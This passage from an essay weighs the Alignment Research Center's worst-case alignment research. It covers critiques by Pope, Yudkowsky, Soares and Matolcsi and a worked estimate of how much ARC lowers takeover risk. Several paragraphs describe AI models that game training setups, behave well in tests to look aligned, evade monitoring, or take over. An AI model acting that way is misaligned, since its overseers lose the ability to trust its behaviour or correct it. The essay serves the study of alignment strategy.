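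Pope accepts that users who try to trick a released model are opponents, and that a badly misaligned AI would be one too. But an AI that nobody has built yet can't interfere with the research intended to prevent it.

A commenter agreed that training is neutral but pointed out that it searches through possible programs for one that scores well. If most combinations of training data and scoring rule lead to an AI that works against its makers, then developers need to think like security engineers when they choose the combination, before any opponent exists. The disagreement is largely about how common such combinations are, which depends on what a network's prior favours.

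The 99% figure is also less reassuring if many developers train many systems. If each of 100 training runs has an independent 1% chance of producing a misaligned AI, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Whether a misaligned AI would cause a disaster depends on how well people and the other systems could contain it.

A technique can also lose its value when no one is attacking it. Christiano warned in 2026 that if developers penalise all the bad behaviour they detect, they may get a model that tries harder to avoid penalties instead of one that behaves well. He thinks recent evidence has made this look more likely. An AI that wanted to be deployed as widely as possible would do whatever made it look aligned in tests, so training would reinforce that motive. Developers would add to this pressure if they kept adjusting their methods until the results looked good.

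Pope's argument is strong against the view that a network's prior is like an attacker that will find every gap. It is weaker against Christiano's main reason for studying extreme cases, which is to find a method general enough for systems that nobody can yet describe. But if researchers already had a technique that worked 99% of the time, a worst-case method could add fairly little.

### The charge that ARC is too optimistic

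Yudkowsky objected in 2021 when Christiano called egregious misalignment a "strange" failure. He suspected Christiano of assuming that some exotic, not-yet-invented technology would prevent it. Christiano replied in the comments on *My research methodology* that he was indeed much more optimistic about such technology, and that this optimism might take 25–50% off the total alignment risk.

They disagreed about the odds mostly because Christiano thought it much more likely that developers could get by with improvised methods until early AI systems had completely changed the situation. So even in 2021, most of his hope didn't depend on his own research programme.

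In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that nearly everyone in AI safety works on problems where they can appear to succeed and then publish a paper claiming success. This criticism doesn't fit ARC very well, since ARC published counterexamples to its own proposals and paid outsiders to look for better proposals.

Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticized ELK more specifically that year. He expects a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its alignment doesn't. Similarly, evolution selected humans for reproducing, but people invented birth control once they became capable enough.

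Soares sees two problems for developers who train a reporter alongside the AI. The AI's new abilities might not come from gradient descent, so developers might be unable to use gradient descent to correct problems with them. He compares this to people's technical knowledge, which comes from culture and not from their genes. The AI might also develop concepts that the reporter can't interpret. Similarly, researchers who scanned mammals' brains throughout their evolution might come to understand vision quite well, then find their tools useless when one species took up abstract mathematics. If the reporter did keep up, it would be going through the same change as the AI, and developers would need a way to keep it honest. Soares concludes that the plan mostly assumes the hard problem away.

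Christiano found this too vague to guide research. ARC had already considered models that search for ideas internally, models in which patterns of thought compete for influence, and models that redesign their own thinking. Some of these pose real problems, but none looked fatal to him. He expected that an aligned AI would try to stay aligned as it changed how it thinks, though it might fail. He also noted that existing alignment schemes fail for more basic reasons, so no pattern of failures requires a sharp left turn to explain it.

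Another researcher objected that Christiano's approach will fail when the hardest step is stating the problem concretely, and that it tends to overlook dangers nobody has thought of. Christiano replied that he used "concrete" to mean specific enough to discuss with examples, not formal.

If Soares is right, worst-case research goes wrong by missing the case that matters, rather than by dwelling on far-fetched ones. The builder-breaker game offers little protection against this mistake, because players can test a scheme only against failures that somebody has imagined. But researchers can't use a warning to decide what to do differently if nobody can turn it into an example. Soares didn't claim that ELK was worthless, and he endorsed work on various other problems.

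### What the same people could do instead

In *My research methodology*, Christiano argues for pursuing theory and experiment in parallel, and he never proposed that other researchers stop working on typical cases. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter. He also thought that researchers needed practice making alignment methods work in real systems, and that experiments might reveal facts that made alignment easier.

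By 2026 he had a more specific reason for keeping some people on theory. He thinks most current approaches tend to fail in the same situations. Many researchers adjust training so that models generalise well, but very capable models might learn to game any training setup, and then none of these adjustments would work. Methods for monitoring AI could all fail once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. Better detection of misalignment would help less if developers had no way to fix what they found. Then a project that relied on different assumptions might add a lot where another of the usual kind would add little.

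He also expects that developers would have only months or years, not decades, to find an alternative after their methods failed. AI systems could help with the research, but people would be busy with emergencies and might not be able to judge unfamiliar solutions quickly. He would therefore like some of the thinking done in advance.

But Christiano acknowledges a strong argument against working at ARC. He thinks there is a 70–80% chance that existing methods could in principle work until AI is broadly superhuman. Even so, AI systems might take over because developers apply those methods badly. Anyone who joins ARC could instead help apply them well.

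A commenter thought this was much too generous to existing methods, which they described as mostly more reinforcement learning and hand-adjusted rewards, with very little chance of working on superintelligent systems. If the commenter is right, a backup plan is worth more than Christiano estimates, but that wouldn't show that ARC has the right one.

### The 2026 estimate

When Christiano returned to ARC, he put numbers on the decision:

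- He guessed that there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman.
- He gave ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.
- He estimated that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

The last figure is a fall of 0.4 percentage points, or one fiftieth of the risk. It includes some smaller benefits that don't require full success. He didn't publish the steps between these numbers, but one way to connect them is to multiply five quantities:

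fall in risk = b × t × e × s × c

Here b is the chance that existing methods break down, t is the chance of a takeover if they do, and e is the share of that danger that ARC would remove if it succeeded. The chance of success is s, and c is the share of that chance that depends on ARC doing the work now. If b is 25%, t is 50%, e is 80%, s is 10% and c is 40%, the product is 0.4%, which matches Christiano's example. The values of t, e and c are invented. The table changes one input at a time.

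| Input changed | New value | Fall in risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.40 |
| Existing methods break down (b) | 20% | 0.32 |
| Existing methods break down (b) | 30% | 0.48 |
| Takeover if they do (t) | 25% | 0.20 |
| Danger that success removes (e) | 20% | 0.10 |
| ARC succeeds (s) | 1% | 0.04 |
| Success depends on ARC's work now (c) | 10% | 0.10 |

Going from one end of Christiano's range for the breakdown of existing methods to the other changes the result only from 0.32 to 0.48. The chance that ARC succeeds matters far more, because informed people disagree about it by a factor of ten or more. The value of success is also uncertain. Christiano is convinced that success would transform alignment, but he says it shouldn't be obvious to others that ARC's plan solves the heart of the problem.

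A reduction of 0.4 points would be large for a small organisation. If ARC had, say, 20 people, each would account for 0.02 points, or a 1 in 5,000 chance of preventing a takeover. The work would misuse their time if they could achieve more than that elsewhere. Christiano thinks very few other options are comparable. He adds that if every safety project with similar resources were equally promising, some would succeed and the risk would fall greatly. Fifty projects that each removed a fiftieth of the remaining risk would reduce it from 20% to about 7%.

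### Matolcsi's verdict

Matolcsi, who left ARC because of doubts about its plans, puts the chance that the ambitious agenda will work at about zero. Colleagues at ARC usually said 10–20%. Matolcsi was nervous about sounding overconfident, but reasoned that with so much at stake, any higher chance would have been a reason to stay. If s is about zero, so is the product above, and only the smaller benefits remain.

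Many of Matolcsi's doubts were about how far ARC's results were from its goals. Matolcsi compared the work to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool while another plans the road in New York.

Matolcsi nevertheless saw a decent chance that a useful technique would come out of the research. Interpretability researchers had found sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's internal activity into simpler features, while pursuing much broader aims. Much of ARC's daily work resembled ordinary interpretability research, and Matolcsi thought people should judge its results by the same standard. He thought the failure of an ambitious plan shouldn't count against ARC when most interpretability researchers have no specific plan for solving alignment. But he considered pursuing a plan that was unlikely to succeed, in the hope of useful by-products, a suboptimal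 use of effort.

An ARC researcher replied that the best case for the work lay between the full plan and a lucky by-product. In the researcher's view, a formal theory of heuristic arguments that convincingly applied to neural networks would probably be useful for something, just as a complete understanding of a network's internals would be. Matolcsi agreed that this would be exciting but doubted that ARC could develop such a theory without dealing with facts that a model simply picks up from its data.

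### The programme's record

Since 2021 the programme has produced several detailed proposals, many counterexamples to them and, more recently, a method that beats sampling on wide random networks. It has not produced an alignment scheme with no known failure story. ARC's researchers no longer rely on the simple form of imitative generalization or on penalties that favour an honest reporter. By the time Matolcsi left, they had also given lower priority to the search for a complete formal language of explanations. Christiano's method would produce roughly this record if it were working as intended but had not yet succeeded, and also if no solution existed, so the discarded proposals are weak evidence either way.

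Other people have taken up ARC's problems more than its solutions. Astral Codex Ten describes ELK as a technical report, a contest and a paradigm, and the contest drew 197 proposals. Imitative generalization has had much less practical influence, and most experiments that resemble parts of it had other purposes. ARC housed a better-known team that tested AI models for dangerous abilities and later became the separate organisation METR. The team's work had nothing to do with Christiano's theoretical agenda, so it shouldn't count as a success of worst-case research.

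A fairer comparison is with Christiano's earlier work on human feedback. Pope credits that method with making language models better at following instructions and less likely to make things up. It fails the worst-case standard, but it has had far more practical effect than anything ARC's theorists have produced. Someone who thinks typical-case methods will be enough could reasonably see the years Christiano spent on theory as the programme's biggest drawback.

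Few people have worked on the programme, so even if all of that work was a mistake, it took only a small part of the field's labour. Christiano and two colleagues wrote the ELK report, and ARC spent $274,000 on prizes. In *My research methodology*, Christiano says that many people work on alignment but very few take his approach. That changed little over the next five years, although he expected ARC to grow rapidly after his return.

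Christiano doesn't think worst-case theory should make up a large part of alignment work. He wrote in 2026 that he had underrated scientific understanding ten years earlier, and that the large majority of alignment work should now go toward building it. He would reserve a bit of effort for the most promising attempts at fundamentally new methods. A critic who accepts this division would need to name a better use for that small share to show that ARC misdirects effort. The closest alternative Christiano mentions is interpretability good enough for developers to train against, which he considers quite similar to ARC's agenda but significantly less likely to succeed.
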